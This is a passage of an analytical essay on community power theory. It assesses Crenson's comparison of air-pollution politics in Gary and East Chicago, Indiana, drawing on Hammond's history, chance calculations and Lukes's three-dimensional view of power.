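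Suppose a city's Chamber of Commerce starts a campaign to attract new factories. It doesn't mention smoke and may never have thought about it. The mayor appoints a committee, the newspaper runs a series of articles about jobs, and everyone begins to judge proposals by whether they will bring in employers. A doctor who wanted to suggest smoke control now has to explain why the city should raise costs for the companies it is trying to attract.

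This is awkward for the pluralists, who treated issues as largely separate. Dahl based his conclusion about New Haven on the finding that different people prevailed on different issues. But if issues affect one another, a group's success on one may decide whether another comes up at all. In the imaginary city, Dahl's tally would include the Chamber's success on development but leave out what might be the more important effect of its campaign.

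Linked issues also weaken the pluralists' claim that almost any dissatisfied group can find a politician to speak for it. A group's chances may depend on which issues people in the city are already discussing. Crenson thought the damage could last, because a minority opinion cannot become a majority opinion if it is never discussed publicly. He concluded that a city could have many competing groups and still exclude some people and subjects from its politics.

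A pluralist could accept the correlation and reject this conclusion. Residents of a city that has lost three factories will talk a lot about development and little about smoke, because most of them want jobs more than clean air. Their priorities would explain why development got attention and pollution didn't, without anyone having kept pollution off the agenda. To answer this objection, Crenson would need to compare cities with similar unemployment, some with development campaigns and some without.

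How the interviewers phrased their questions could also matter. If they asked each informant to name the city's most important problems, someone who named development had less room to name air pollution. The two issues would then appear to compete even if the council had time for both. Asking about each issue separately would avoid this.

Later writers have disagreed about how growth and clean air are related. In *The Politics of Air Pollution*, Gonzalez (2005) argues that local economic elites drive clean air policy. Smoke lowers property values, so landowners have a financial reason to want it gone. A campaign for growth might then include a campaign against smoke in a city run by landowners, but probably not in one run by a steel company. Crenson's finding may therefore apply mainly to cities where "development" means heavy industry.

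The sociologist William Domhoff describes a different connection between development and environmental issues. He says the landed interests that promote growth soon attract determined opponents, most often neighbourhoods and environmentalists, though sometimes only after the growth has succeeded. If he is right, attention to development may drive out environmental issues at first and provoke them a few years later. Crenson could have conducted his interviews while many cities were still in the first stage.

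### What one year can show

The 1967 interviews recorded each city's situation at one time, but Crenson's original question was about delay, which he could study in Gary and East Chicago by comparing the dates of two ordinances. In the survey, a city where nobody had ever raised air pollution could look the same as one that had argued about it for years, passed a law and stopped discussing it. Pittsburgh is a possible example of the second kind. Its county had a smoke control bureau by 1950, so if informants there said little about smoke in 1967, they may have thought the problem was already being dealt with.

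A 1950 report in the American Planning Association's archive repeats an estimate that all but four American cities with more than 250,000 people had already adopted some form of air pollution control. In a city that had controls, an argument about smoke in 1967 was probably about whether to enforce or strengthen an existing law. Industry's reputation might affect that kind of argument differently than it affects a first proposal, since officials who already have inspectors and a budget can keep the issue alive without a citizens' campaign.

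The two Indiana cities show the difficulty. East Chicago was not among the 51 cities, although neighbouring Hammond was. Gary was included, but its ordinance was five years old when the interviewers arrived, so its informants were describing a city that had already taken up air pollution, while Crenson wanted to explain why it had not done so earlier.

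## Were the two cities alike enough to support the conclusion?

Crenson's comparison follows the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill named in *A System of Logic* (1843). A researcher compares a case in which something happened with one in which it did not. If the two cases agree in every circumstance except one, that circumstance is the cause, or an indispensable part of it. Mill's example was a man shot through the heart. He was alive a moment earlier and nothing else about him had changed, so the wound killed him.

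Mill doubted that anyone could use the method in politics. He imagined a researcher looking for two nations that were alike in everything except their policy on foreign trade. He argued that no such pair could exist, because whatever led the nations to adopt different policies would be another difference between them.

U.S. Steel held its position in Gary partly because it had built the city, on empty shore, for its own workers. East Chicago already had 3,411 residents in 1900, before Inland Steel, later its largest steelmaker, built a mill there. A city planned by a company may attract different settlers from one that existed before the company arrived, and its residents may expect different things of their local government. Either difference could affect how readily people complain about smoke, even if nobody is afraid of the company.

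No two real cities are alike in every respect but one, as Mill's method of difference requires, so it is more useful to ask which differences between Gary and East Chicago could have produced the thirteen-year gap.

### The company and the party

The most obvious problem is that Crenson's two suspected causes occur together.

| | Strong party organization | Weak party organization |
|---|---|---|
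| One dominant company | Gary | (no city) |
| Several companies | (no city) | East Chicago |

A third city with either one dominant company and a weak party, or several companies and a strong party, would help separate the effects of company and party. If a one-company city with a weak party had also waited until the 1960s to regulate air pollution, a strong party could not have caused its delay.

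Crenson's description of East Chicago's politics may also need correcting. *Building a Latino Machine* (Aguilar, 2022), a history dissertation covering 1945 to 2010, reports that by the 1970s journalists were calling the city "the last political machine in America". It describes how ethnic Mexicans and Puerto Ricans, seeking jobs and offices, canvassed and voted for the candidates of a machine that people of European descent already ran. In return, their representatives could hand out work in departments such as parks and schools. The machine also paid people for work they had not done and offered public works in exchange for votes.

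This counts against the claim that East Chicago had no strong party organization in 1949, but does not refute it. A machine divided by rival factions in one decade can be controlled by a single boss in the next. Aguilar is mainly interested in how Latino residents gained power, over a much longer period than Crenson was describing.

If the machine was already strong in 1949, Crenson got an important fact about East Chicago wrong, but his argument about U.S. Steel would be stronger, because both cities would have had strong parties and party strength could not explain why one acted so much earlier. If the machine became strong only in the 1950s, the original problem remains. Election returns could help decide between these possibilities. A party that regularly lost its own primaries in the late 1940s, or whose councilmen voted against one another, was probably not a strong machine.

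### Size, population and smoke

The 1950 census counted about 134,000 people in Gary and 54,000 in East Chicago. A city's size could make it quicker or slower to act on pollution. In a small city, fifty angry residents can fill the council chamber, and the councilmen will know some of them by name. But a large city has more doctors, lawyers and clubs that might start a campaign. Nearly all of the country's biggest cities had some form of air pollution control by 1950. If size mattered in Indiana as it seems to have mattered elsewhere, Gary should have acted first, which makes its delay slightly more puzzling.

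The racial difference between the cities is harder to set aside. Black residents made up about 29 per cent of Gary's population in the 1950 census and 39 per cent in 1960, and by the early 1970s they were a majority. Many of East Chicago's steelworkers had come from abroad. About 40 per cent of the city's residents in 1930 were foreign-born, many of them Poles, Hungarians, Austrians, Greeks and Czechs, and it had a large Mexican community. Both cities had working-class populations, which may have been similar in income and occupation. But a campaign for cleaner air needs people from different neighbourhoods to work together, and Gary's division between black and white residents could have made that difficult even without U.S. Steel's influence.

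The two cities' smoke may also have been less comparable than it looks. At East Chicago's industrial height, its planners had zoned only 10.7 per cent of the land for housing and more than 70 per cent for industry, so most people there must have lived close to a plant. Even if the two cities had the same average amount of dust in the air, their residents may have lived at very different distances from the worst of it.

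Nobody at the time had good figures on where the dust came from. The General Accounting Office's 1971 audit, *Federally Assisted Air Pollution Control Programs in the Chicago Metropolitan Region*, reports that none of the local agencies on the Indiana side had completed an inventory of emissions. Crenson could compare how dirty the air was in the two cities, but he could not have compared each plant's share of the dust with any precision. Those shares could matter politically, because a councilman can support an ordinance without appearing to attack any one plant when the dust comes from a dozen of them, but everyone knows whom the ordinance is aimed at when one mill produces nearly all of it.

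East Chicago, like Gary, depended heavily on one steelmaker, which complicates the picture of a one-company town next to a town with a healthy mixture of companies. East Chicago's Inland Steel became one of the ten largest steel companies in the country after the war and employed 25,000 people. *Epitaph for a Model City* (Muskie 1973), which reprints a *Washington Post* article by Godfrey Hodgson and George Crile in the Congressional Record, gives the Gary mill's peak workforce as 32,000. Relative to the size of each city, Inland was the larger employer. The comparison is rough, because steelworkers commuted and some of Inland's employees may have worked elsewhere. Unlike Gary, East Chicago had other companies to fall back on and did not owe its existence to any of its employers.

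### Hammond

Hammond borders both East Chicago and Gary and had nearly 112,000 people in 1960. Its economy was more diversified than either city's, according to the article *Hammond, Indiana* on Kris Yotam's wiki. If smoke is easier to regulate in a city that no single company dominates, Hammond should have regulated it at least as early as East Chicago did.

Hammond appears to have been the slowest of the three cities to regulate air pollution. Its council passed a law "to regulate smoke and control air quality" on 23 January 1967, according to the City of Hammond's *Ordinance No. 3588*, which amends that law. This was 18 years after East Chicago's ordinance and five years after Gary's. Hammond's air pollution department, with a staff of five, also dates from 1967. The city may have had a narrower smoke rule earlier, since a plant manager in 1939 defended his smokestack by saying it complied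 with a city ordinance.

That manager, Max Robbins, worked for Federated Metals, which opened a smelter in the Robertsdale section of Hammond early in 1939. The plant stood about a block from St. Adalbert's church and school. According to the Whiting-Robertsdale Historical Society's *Federated Metals was a Pollution Problem from the Start* (2018), within days children were coughing too much to get through their lessons and several had gone home sick. John Tokarz, a resident, led a group to see city officials. In March the secretary of the health board gave the company sixty days to eliminate the fumes.

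Hundreds of residents came to a council meeting in April. One woman told Robbins he could live in her house rent-free if he thought he could stand the smoke. In August the company promised a 300-foot stack but asked for another 70 days to build it, and the city's health inspector responded by getting a criminal warrant against company officials. The company won in court that autumn because, the judge said, witnesses had contradicted one another and nobody had proved the irritants came from the smelter. The company built the taller stack anyway, and the inspector reported the following March that the protests had stopped.

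Air pollution became an issue in Hammond ten years before East Chicago passed its ordinance, although Hammond did not pass a general law until 1967. Somebody therefore raised the matter for decision in Hammond well before anyone did in Gary, unless Crenson's account leaves out a much earlier campaign in Gary. Comparing only the dates of the two cities' laws would suggest that Hammond neglected air pollution for even longer than Gary.

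This contradicts any simple rule that a city with several employers will soon pass an ordinance. It is easier to reconcile with Crenson's claim about reputation. Federated Metals was a newcomer, and even in 1946 its plant had only 350 employees. People in Robertsdale had no long habit of deferring to it and could trace their trouble to the week it opened, whereas people in Gary had never known their city without the mill.

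Also, the Hammond protesters wanted one plant to stop making their children ill, not a general ordinance. Once the taller stack had spread the fumes over a wider area, the most active people in town had less reason to push for a law covering every chimney. Complaints did return. In 1941 a councilman denounced what he had heard were attempts by the company to pay residents for damaged property, and St. Adalbert's complained again in 1944. A city can go on like this for many years, dealing with its smoke one neighbourhood at a time.

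Another piece of evidence from Hammond is a reason to be cautious about the claim that U.S. Steel did nothing. *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (Indiana Historical Bureau, 2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official who dealt with the Federated Metals plant, on how companies avoided enforcement. He said in 1969 that a phone call to city hall or a councilman was sometimes enough, if the caller mentioned that "we could move this operation". Such a call is a fairly crude act of power, but it would not appear in the minutes. If anyone at U.S. Steel made one in the 1950s, Crenson could have learned of it only from the caller or the person called. There is no evidence that anyone made such a call. But a researcher who writes that a reputation worked "unsupported by acts of power" can only mean acts that he was in a position to discover.

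### How much could be chance?

When a city acts might depend on something as small as one energetic doctor. The 1950 report in the American Planning Association's archive describes how the local medical association in Providence, Rhode Island, started the movement for smoke control and helped to draft an ordinance in 1947. It also cites the Chamber of Commerce in Waterloo, Iowa, which said that getting a programme adopted took ten years because people feared unfair regulations. If timing depends so much on who happens to live in a city, two otherwise identical cities could easily act many years apart.

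A simple calculation gives some idea of how easily. Suppose that in every year each city has a 10 per cent chance of passing an ordinance, regardless of its companies, its parties or what the other city does. Start counting in the first year in which at least one of them acts. The chance that only one acts in that year is 0.18/0.19, or about 95 per cent. The other city must then go at least 12 more years without acting, which has a probability of 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent. Multiplying the two gives:

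chance of a gap of 13 years or more = 2 × 0.9^13 / 1.9 ≈ 0.27

About 27 per cent of such pairs would therefore have a gap at least as long as the one between East Chicago and Gary by chance alone. If someone had predicted beforehand that Gary would be slower, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of Gary being slower by at least this much through luck.

The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were 5 per cent each year, 53 per cent of pairs would have a gap of 13 years or more, but at 20 per cent, only 6 per cent would. The true chance must have changed over time, since a disaster like Donora made an ordinance more likely everywhere for a year or two. Events that affect both cities tend to bring the dates of their ordinances closer together, which makes a long gap harder to attribute to luck.

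How a researcher chooses the pair also matters. Suppose somebody looks at five pairs of similar cities and writes about the one with the most striking difference. If each city has a 10 per cent chance of acting in any given year, the chance that at least one of the five pairs has a gap of 13 years or more is about 79 per cent. Gary and East Chicago are interesting because one acted so much later than the other, so selection is a concern even if Crenson had other good reasons for choosing them.

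The argument still fails when Hammond is added, because three identical cities, each with the same 10 per cent chance per year of passing an ordinance, would pass them over a span of 18 years or more about 29 per cent of the time.

None of this makes luck the best explanation. Crenson also had interviews, and a participant's memory of executives nodding sympathetically is evidence that the dates can't provide. But the dates add little to that evidence. The survey of 51 cities therefore matters a great deal to his case, because one energetic doctor can change the date in one city but is unlikely to produce a pattern across all of them.

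### Gary after 1962

We can also compare Gary with itself at a later date, as in Mill's example of the man who is shot. Gary kept the same company, the same steel mill, and many of the same residents. If U.S. Steel's dominance was enough to keep air pollution from becoming an issue, it should have continued to do so.

Gary's new ordinance made little immediate difference. The General Accounting Office's audit lists three local agency staff in East Chicago in January 1965 and none in Gary. In 1964, Gary had spent $12,020, or about 7 cents per resident, and East Chicago had spent $11,325, or about 20 cents per resident. But by 1969, Gary was spending $70,528 of its own money, nearly six times as much as in 1964, and had eight employees to East Chicago's five.

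Szymanski examines how institutional legacies, meaning the agencies and practices that earlier policies leave behind, shaped air pollution control in New Jersey and Ohio. In East Chicago, 16 years of regulation had apparently left an agency with only three employees. Federal officials considered all the programmes in northwest Indiana too short of staff and expertise to do much more than a minimal job. This weakens the idea that the 1949 ordinance was the kind of victory over the steel companies that Gary could not manage, because a company might not bother to fight a law that hardly anyone was going to enforce.

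Gary had once hesitated to raise the subject of air pollution, but that changed largely under Richard Hatcher, who became mayor in 1968. Greer describes his administration's efforts to control pollution from the mill as serious, though only moderately successful, and says that whatever energy Gary had for environmental reform went into air pollution. Public interest law firms offered to sue U.S. Steel, the city's largest employer, over the smoke. U.S. Steel itself sued the city's air pollution board over an order concerning the mill's emissions, and in 1971 the county's Superior Court, the first court to hear the case, upheld the order.

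The company's economic dominance was much the same in both periods, so it cannot have been enough by itself to keep pollution from becoming an issue. Crenson could reply that his explanation concerned reputation, and that a company can remain a city's largest employer while people become less afraid of it. That is possible, but nobody measured U.S. Steel's reputation in 1955 and again in 1970.

Too many other things had changed as well. Congress had passed the Clean Air Act of 1963, and federal grants to Gary's agency began in 1965. The Santa Barbara oil spill in 1969 and the first Earth Day in 1970 had turned pollution into a national cause. Hatcher was also an insurgent, elected with strong support from black voters whom earlier administrations had neglected. His success is some evidence that the party mattered, since Gary's campaign against the mill's smoke gained force when someone from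 outside the old political organization became mayor. But he took office as the whole country was becoming concerned about air pollution, and a more conventional mayor might also have found it hard to ignore.

### Who could work with whom

The historian Andrew Hurley studied Gary's pollution from 1945 to 1980 in his book *Environmental Inequalities* (1995). Lucas (2019), in *Hurley, Andrew. Environmental Inequalities*, emphasizes Hurley's range of sources, including newspapers, census data and union archives. Hurley describes a coalition that crossed lines of race and class to challenge the mill over its coke ovens, which heat coal to make fuel for the blast furnaces. The coalition formed while Hatcher was mayor and later broke apart. According to the bookseller Flexpub's summary, Hurley argues that manufacturers and affluent white suburbanites exploited divisions of race and class to protect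 their interests.

Crenson's account of Gary focuses on the relationship between the company and everyone else, and largely leaves out the relationships among residents. If Hurley is right, those mattered at least as much. A white steelworker and a black steelworker might both hate the smoke but have no organization in which they could say so together. Each might then keep quiet because a campaign by half the city looked hopeless, and an outsider could easily mistake their silence for fear of U.S. Steel.

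The Calumet Community Congress illustrates the difficulty. About 1,500 people, most of them white, met in a Hammond high school in December 1970 to found it. They represented 143 groups, including churches, union locals and anti-pollution campaigners, and heard a message from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacking U.S. Steel. The organizers had planned a parallel organization for black residents, but only about 100 people came to its founding meeting. Hatcher's administration, which did not want anyone else organizing black residents in Gary, had packed that meeting with its own supporters.

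The Congress also provides a test of the Gary activist's belief that a fight would have helped. John Krupa, the chairman of the county's Democratic Party, had denounced the organizers as agents of godless Communism. In the article that Muskie reprinted, Staughton Lynd, a historian and one of the organizers, recalled that they had been sitting around wondering how to get attention. He thought they would never have drawn 1,000 people without Krupa's attack.

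That supports Crenson's suggestion that open opposition can do more for an issue than silence. But the opposition also did harm. Several Protestant groups withdrew because they were nervous about association with radicals, and the leader of the Congress dismissed Lynd. If U.S. Steel had publicly attacked Gary's clean air activists in the 1950s, the activists might have got the public fight they wanted but lost half their members.

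### Air and water under one mayor

The best controlled comparison in Gary's history may be between its air and water pollution in Hatcher's first years. The polluter, mayor and party system were the same for both. The city made a serious effort to deal with air pollution but took no substantive action on water pollution, which had not been a public issue before the 1967 campaign. U.S. Steel's general power over Gary cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in both cases.

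The most likely explanation is that the smoke stayed in Gary, while the mill's waste flowed away towards Chicago. Gary's drinking water contained a lot of iron and tasted unpleasant, but Greer judged it relatively safe. This complicates Crenson's argument because it suggests that people are much more likely to raise a problem that hurts them directly, even when the same powerful company is responsible. But it does not explain the silence about smoke in the 1950s, when the smoke hurt people just as directly.

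Greer gave five reasons for the inaction on water, including fear of U.S. Steel. Later events allow a rough test of some of the others. At first, Hatcher did not control the Board of Health or have a majority on the city council. In January 1971 he was able to appoint his own health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, and that year's elections gave him a council majority. If the lack of control had been the main obstacle, an ordinance should have followed.

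Bornstein asked the state to analyse samples from the Grand Calumet River, and it refused. In June 1971 he obtained a search warrant, went to the mill and took his own samples, which no city official had done before. The mill's superintendent called it a "raid". State and federal authorities did nothing with the results, and Mayor Hatcher did not give Bornstein any more power to act alone. Hatcher had promised a water pollution ordinance in his 1967 platform, but in 1971 he promised one only "if it seems advisable". Bornstein eventually resigned, partly because he felt that City Hall had not supported him.

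Because there was still no ordinance after two of the obstacles were gone, fear of U.S. Steel becomes a more plausible explanation. The low priority that Hatcher's aides gave to water and the lack of public pressure also become more plausible explanations, since neither had changed. The episode supports Crenson's view that officials in Gary could hold back because of the company, but it doesn't show how much of the delay was due to that.

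It also shows a company behaving quite differently from the one in Crenson's account. U.S. Steel contested orders on both air and water and repeatedly obtained extensions of federal deadlines. When the state board ordered it to treat its waste, it appealed and won, partly because the board had failed to keep a transcript of its first hearing. When its executives nodded sympathetically at activists in the 1950s, they faced no legal order that would cost the company money. Once governments began to issue such orders, the company hired lawyers to contest them. Crenson's claim that inaction was the company's most effective form of influence may therefore be true only of the period before anyone had the authority and the will to regulate it.

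### Gary today

By 2026 the mill's pollution was clearly a public issue. In *Steel pollution still plagues Northwest Indiana*, Williams (2026) interviewed Terry Steagall, who spent 41 years in the region's mills and now works with a residents' group called Gary Advocates for Responsible Development. Steagall argues that nobody will move to downtown Gary until somebody cleans up the environment there. The city's population fell from more than 150,000 in 1980 to fewer than 70,000 in 2020. The mill is still running, and it released 182 tons of toxic pollutants into the air in 2022, according to an analysis cited by the campaign group Public Citizen. Activists want regulators to consider the combined effect of all the plants in an area, but E&E News' *Biden's other green promise* explains that regulators typically issue permits for each plant in isolation. Residents also have less chance of settling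 the matter locally than they did under Hatcher. Indiana ended its contracts with all the local air pollution agencies in 2009, according to the City of Hammond's *Environmental Management*, so people in Gary who object to the smoke now have to persuade state or federal officials.

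## Does Gary's silence show that U.S. Steel had power over it?

There are doubts about how well East Chicago matches Gary, but even if U.S. Steel's dominance did delay the smoke issue in Gary, the delay might not have been an exercise of power. People who say that U.S. Steel had power over Gary's silence usually mean that the company had some responsibility for it. But something can cause a delay without being responsible for it, as when a mountain range delays a railway for decades.

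Lukes thinks a researcher who claims that U.S. Steel had power over Gary must give grounds for expecting that people there would have thought or acted differently if the company had behaved differently. The researcher must also identify how the company stopped them. Gary had no open conflict over air pollution for years, so no losing side had said publicly what it wanted.

Lukes thought Crenson had met both requirements. People would presumably rather not breathe poison, even if they never say so, and Crenson had evidence that similar people demanded cleaner air in cities where industry was weaker. The mechanism was U.S. Steel's reputation combined with its inaction. Lukes added that a fuller explanation would have to include other institutions and ideology.

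### Three views of power

Lukes distinguishes three views of power, which would send a researcher in Gary to look for different things.

Dahl and Polsby, who held the one-dimensional view of power, looked for power in open disputes and defined people's interests as the policy preferences they reveal by taking part in politics. A researcher who applied this view in Gary in the early 1950s would have found no dispute about smoke and therefore no power to measure.

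Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional view of power also includes grievances that people have but cannot get onto the agenda. A researcher using this view might look for a doctor in Gary who had drafted a smoke ordinance but never proposed it.

On the three-dimensional view, which is Lukes's own, power can also keep people from forming a grievance by influencing what they notice and want. A resident who thinks of soot as a kind of weather has no unvoiced complaint. The conflict is then between the company's interests and the resident's "real interests", meaning what she would choose if she could choose independently of the company's power. Lukes insists that she is the one who identifies these interests. Otherwise, as he recognizes, anyone could claim to be coercing people for their own good.

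Lukes places Crenson's study on the border between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional views. It resembles Bachrach and Baratz's work on nondecisions but goes further than their book in three respects. First, they treated a nondecision as a kind of decision, while Crenson allowed that a company could keep an issue from being raised by doing nothing. Second, he attributed power to an institution and not only to the people who ran it. Third, he saw in political institutions "something like an inarticulate ideology", which can keep discontent from becoming a demand.

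The claim about residents' real interests comes from Lukes, not Crenson, and a reader can reject it and still accept what Crenson says about reputation.

The evidence from Gary is strongest for the period after activists began visiting U.S. Steel's executives. By then they plainly had a grievance, and the two-dimensional view is enough to describe what happened to them. The case is famous for the earlier silence, but for that period we have no record of a complaint or of one being shelved. Bachrach and Baratz presume that people who show no grievance agree with how things are. To overturn that presumption, the researcher has to show what the residents would have done in different circumstances.

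### Would Gary have complained?

It isn't obvious what to compare Gary with, because the city wouldn't exist without U.S. Steel. The useful comparison is with an imagined city that has the same mill, smoke and wages, but where nobody expects the company to punish or abandon the city over a pollution ordinance. East Chicago is only a rough approximation.

Lukes's premise that people would rather not breathe poison is also too weak for his argument, because people want many things that they never campaign for. To explain the absence of an issue, he needs grounds for thinking that some residents would have turned the preference into a demand. The other cities give him some support, because people there did make that demand.

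Frederick Frey, in his 1971 comment on Wolfinger, suggested another reason to expect a demand. He would suspect a nonissue where there are glaring inequalities in things people say they value, and those who have less don't try to get more. This test doesn't require a researcher to decide what people's real interests are. If Gary's residents said they valued their health and knew that people in the suburbs breathed much cleaner air, their silence would be surprising given what they said they valued. But a researcher can use Frey's test only to decide where to look, since people may have a good reason for putting up with an inequality.

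The obvious reason for Gary to stay silent was work. Lukes twice assumes, in passing, that controlling pollution would not mean unemployment. He needs this assumption to treat the choice as one between poison and clean air. If pollution controls might put people out of work, residents had to weigh cleaner air against some risk of losing their wages, and a sensible person could choose the smoke.

Polsby made this objection to Crenson in the 1980 edition of *Community Power and Political Theory*. According to *Between Choice and Sacrifice* (Morag-Levine, 1994), Polsby suggested that cities might have treated pollution differently because their preferences differed, rather than because of differences in power. A community could be united in pursuing prosperity and accepting the dirt that came with it.

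#### The case that residents made a trade

Nearly everyone in Gary had moved there, or had parents or grandparents who moved there, after the mill opened. The mill brought both smoke and jobs, and people kept coming. Lukes himself cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons subordinate people comply, including that they get enough in return to acquiesce most of the time. He also cites Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who doubted that whole populations stay deluded about their interests. A steelworker with a mortgage could judge for himself what the mill was worth to him.

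Even a small fear about jobs could have been enough. Let B be what cleaner air is worth to a household, L what it would lose if the mill laid off its main earner, and p the amount by which the household thinks an ordinance would raise the chance of that happening. Leaving aside the effort of campaigning, the household gains from an ordinance only if

B > pL

Suppose that over ten years cleaner air is worth $500 to a household and a layoff would cost it $10,000. The household should then oppose a clean air ordinance if it thinks the ordinance would raise its risk of a layoff by more than 5 percentage points, even if nobody has threatened or deceived it.

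#### The case that the company's position forced the trade

The same inequality shows how a dominant employer can affect the choice without doing anything. If a laid-off worker could quickly find similar work at another company, the loss might be $2,000 instead of $10,000, and the household would accept an extra risk of up to 25 per cent. People in a city with several employers could therefore be more willing to oppose smoke than people in Gary, even if they valued clean air no more.

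Inland Steel was only a few miles away, which complicates this argument. An individual steelworker from Gary might have found a job there, but thousands could not have at once. Gary's shopkeepers and homeowners would also have lost a great deal if U.S. Steel's mill had closed, wherever its workers went.

The trade-off between smoke and wages also depended on who would pay for the equipment. Greer thought that working-class people generally had good reason to suspect they would end up bearing the cost of environmental reforms. But politics partly determined who paid. In the late 1960s U.S. Steel and other large polluters campaigned successfully for tax changes that moved much of the cost to the public, and Indiana, competing with other states for industry, abolished taxes on spending for pollution control. If shareholders or taxpayers could pay for the equipment, a household's choice between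 smoke and wages did not depend only on how steel is made.

The choice between jobs and cleaner air can also change over time. The Environmental Resilience Institute's *Modernizing Northwest Indiana steel mills could bring major economic, community benefits* (2026) describes modelling in which cleaner technology would protect thousands of steel jobs in the region while reducing pollution. Indiana Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, commissioned the work. It concerns today's mills, so we can't use it to estimate the economic cost of an ordinance in 1955.

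Morag-Levine gives a reason to distrust claims that a community has consented. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency decided to leave industrial smells to local complaint, partly because it thought communities differed in what they would tolerate. She studied three disputes over foundries and found that the consenting community was largely a fiction. In Berkeley, California, the Pacific Steel Casting Company was surprised when its long-quiet neighbours began to oppose it in the early 1980s. Some testified that they had smelled the foundry for years before working out where the smell came from. Most of the people who earned wages at the foundry lived elsewhere, away from its fumes.

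In Gary the two groups overlapped much more, which makes Polsby's explanation more plausible there than in Berkeley. But many people in Gary breathed the smoke without working at the mill, and a household's decision to accept the smoke was not always made by all its members.

The Berkeley case also gives reason to doubt predictions of lost jobs. The company argued that it would go bankrupt if regulators refused a permit for its newest plant, and that no known method could control the odour. A union president later warned that more than 300 jobs were at stake. Under pressure from neighbours and regulators, the company installed carbon filters, for $806,000 in 1985 and about $1.8 million in 1991. By almost all accounts the air improved greatly, and the foundry was still running in 1994. But Gary's mill was vastly larger, and Greer thought that bringing its water pollution alone within the legal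 limits might cost several hundred million dollars. The fear of lost jobs in Gary was therefore not necessarily exaggerated.

#### What would separate them

People who have knowingly made a trade-off can usually talk about it. If Gary's residents had weighed smoke against wages, we should find them saying so in union minutes or letters to the newspaper, perhaps with some irritation at outsiders who complained about the smoke. If they were afraid to object, we should find them avoiding the subject, or raising it privately and asking others not to repeat it. If it had never occurred to them to object, we should find few signs of either a trade-off or fear.

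It would also help to know who complained first. If residents had accepted the pollution in exchange for wages, the first complaints should have come from people who depended least on the mill, such as pensioners with incomes from elsewhere. If mill workers complained as soon as they had a union or a mayor to protect them, they had probably been unhappy with the trade. The later campaign against the coke ovens, which Hurley's *Environmental Inequalities* treats as part of a wider grass-roots movement, suggests that they had been unhappy. But national opinion about pollution had changed by then, and residents' opinions may have changed too.

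Lukes recommends watching how people behave in "abnormal times", when an apparatus of power relaxes, and how they respond to opportunities to escape. His example is India's caste system. Some lower castes adopted the customs of Brahmins in order to rise, and many Untouchables converted to religions that preached equality, although outsiders often thought that the lower castes accepted their place. He admits that such evidence is indirect and never conclusive.

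The national strike of 1959, which shut most of the steel industry for 116 days, was an abnormal time for Gary. Residents had cleaner air but no wages from the mill. Letters and interviews from those months might show whether anyone noticed the cleaner air and wanted to keep it, although families living on strike pay would have had more urgent worries.

None of this would show whether smoke control would really have led U.S. Steel to cut jobs in Gary. To find out, a researcher would need the company's own estimates of what smoke control would cost there, and a record of what it did where it already faced regulation. The company also ran mills around Pittsburgh, where smoke control came earlier. If it met the rules there without cutting jobs, Gary's residents were giving up clean air to avoid a loss that the company did not need to impose. But if it moved work away from regulated mills, they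 had good reason to fear losing jobs.

Until somebody finds such evidence, Lukes's first requirement is only partly met. Most people in Gary would almost certainly have preferred cleaner air if they lost nothing by it. We do not know how many would have demanded it given what they expected to lose, or how far U.S. Steel was responsible for that expected loss.

### Can a company exercise power by doing nothing?

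Lukes sees no objection in principle to treating inaction as a cause. If acting would have had definite consequences, failing to act can also have definite consequences, such as keeping an issue from appearing. He calls the relation between U.S. Steel's inaction and the public silence about air pollution an "admirable case in point".

The argument that U.S. Steel exercised power through inaction is strong for the later years, when activists were asking the company to take a position. It did not answer them, and one activist thought that any answer, for or against, would have helped. In the earlier years, nobody had asked the company anything. Its inaction would then have to be a failure to do something like publicly accept smoke control, and companies rarely volunteer to be regulated.

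Another difficulty is that U.S. Steel was not the only institution that did nothing. If the steelworkers' union had demanded an ordinance in 1950, smoke would have become an issue at once, and the same is true of the newspaper and perhaps the churches. If an institution exercises power whenever it fails to take an action that would have changed the outcome, then many other institutions in Gary exercised power over the smoke too, and this meaning of power does not distinguish U.S. Steel from them.

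U.S. Steel differs from the other silent groups in that they may have been silent because of it. The union had reason to think about what the company might do, while the company had little reason to think about what the churches might do. This explanation depends on the company's reputation and on others' dependence on it, so the company's inaction explains less than Lukes suggests, at least for the early period. U.S. Steel could have spoken often on other subjects without making much difference, as long as everyone still expected it to object to smoke control.

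Lukes originally defined power by its exercise, as A affecting B in a manner contrary to B's interests. In the 2005 edition of his book, he called this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use or need to use. He also regretted treating people as if each had a single set of interests, when they usually have several that conflict. A steelworker, for example, may want both his wages and healthy lungs.

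If power is a capacity, U.S. Steel very probably had power over Gary throughout, because it could have moved investment elsewhere and nobody in the city could have stopped it. This is true whether or not the company had any effect on the smoke issue, so having this power doesn't by itself explain the silence. A researcher still has to show that people were responding to it and not to something else, such as the local party's indifference.

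#### If the party would have been enough

Lukes makes a distinction that suits the problem of the party, although he does not apply it to Gary. Suppose two people push a car that either could move alone. Each pushes hard enough to move it, but neither affects whether it moves. Lukes says that each exercises "operative" power, whereas someone whose action changes the result exercises "effective" power.

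If Gary's party leaders would have ignored smoke anyway, and U.S. Steel's reputation would also have been enough to keep people quiet, then the company's power was operative but not effective, because removing its reputation alone would have changed nothing. One would also have to remove the party's strength, as a comparison with East Chicago does if its party really was weak in 1949. The failure to separate the two causes is therefore less damaging to a claim that the company's power was operative than to a claim that it was effective. But the comparison doesn't establish that the power was operative, because we can't tell from East Chicago whether the company's reputation would have been enough by itself.

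#### Whether the company had to know

U.S. Steel's executives may have had no idea that people in Gary were keeping quiet because of the company. Lukes thinks the company could still have exercised power over them. He imagines a drug company that sells a medicine without knowing it is dangerous, and argues that it exercises power over its customers because it could have found out. By contrast, he says that cigarette companies did not exercise such power before anyone thought smoking might be harmful.

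U.S. Steel had two things to find out. The first was that smoke could injure people, and after the deaths near its own plants at Donora, the company could hardly claim that the question had never come up. The second was that its reputation was keeping Gary from discussing the subject. It had at least a strong hint of this once activists came to its offices. Before that, an executive could have asked the mayor, but a mayor who feared the company might well have said that everyone was content.

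I think Lukes's rule is more convincing as a rule about blame than about power. The early cigarette companies affected whether their customers lived or died just as much as the later ones did, but the later companies had a reason to stop. Similarly, U.S. Steel's effect on Gary would have been just as large if its executives could not have learned of it, but then no one could reasonably complain that they did nothing about it.

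### Power or luck?

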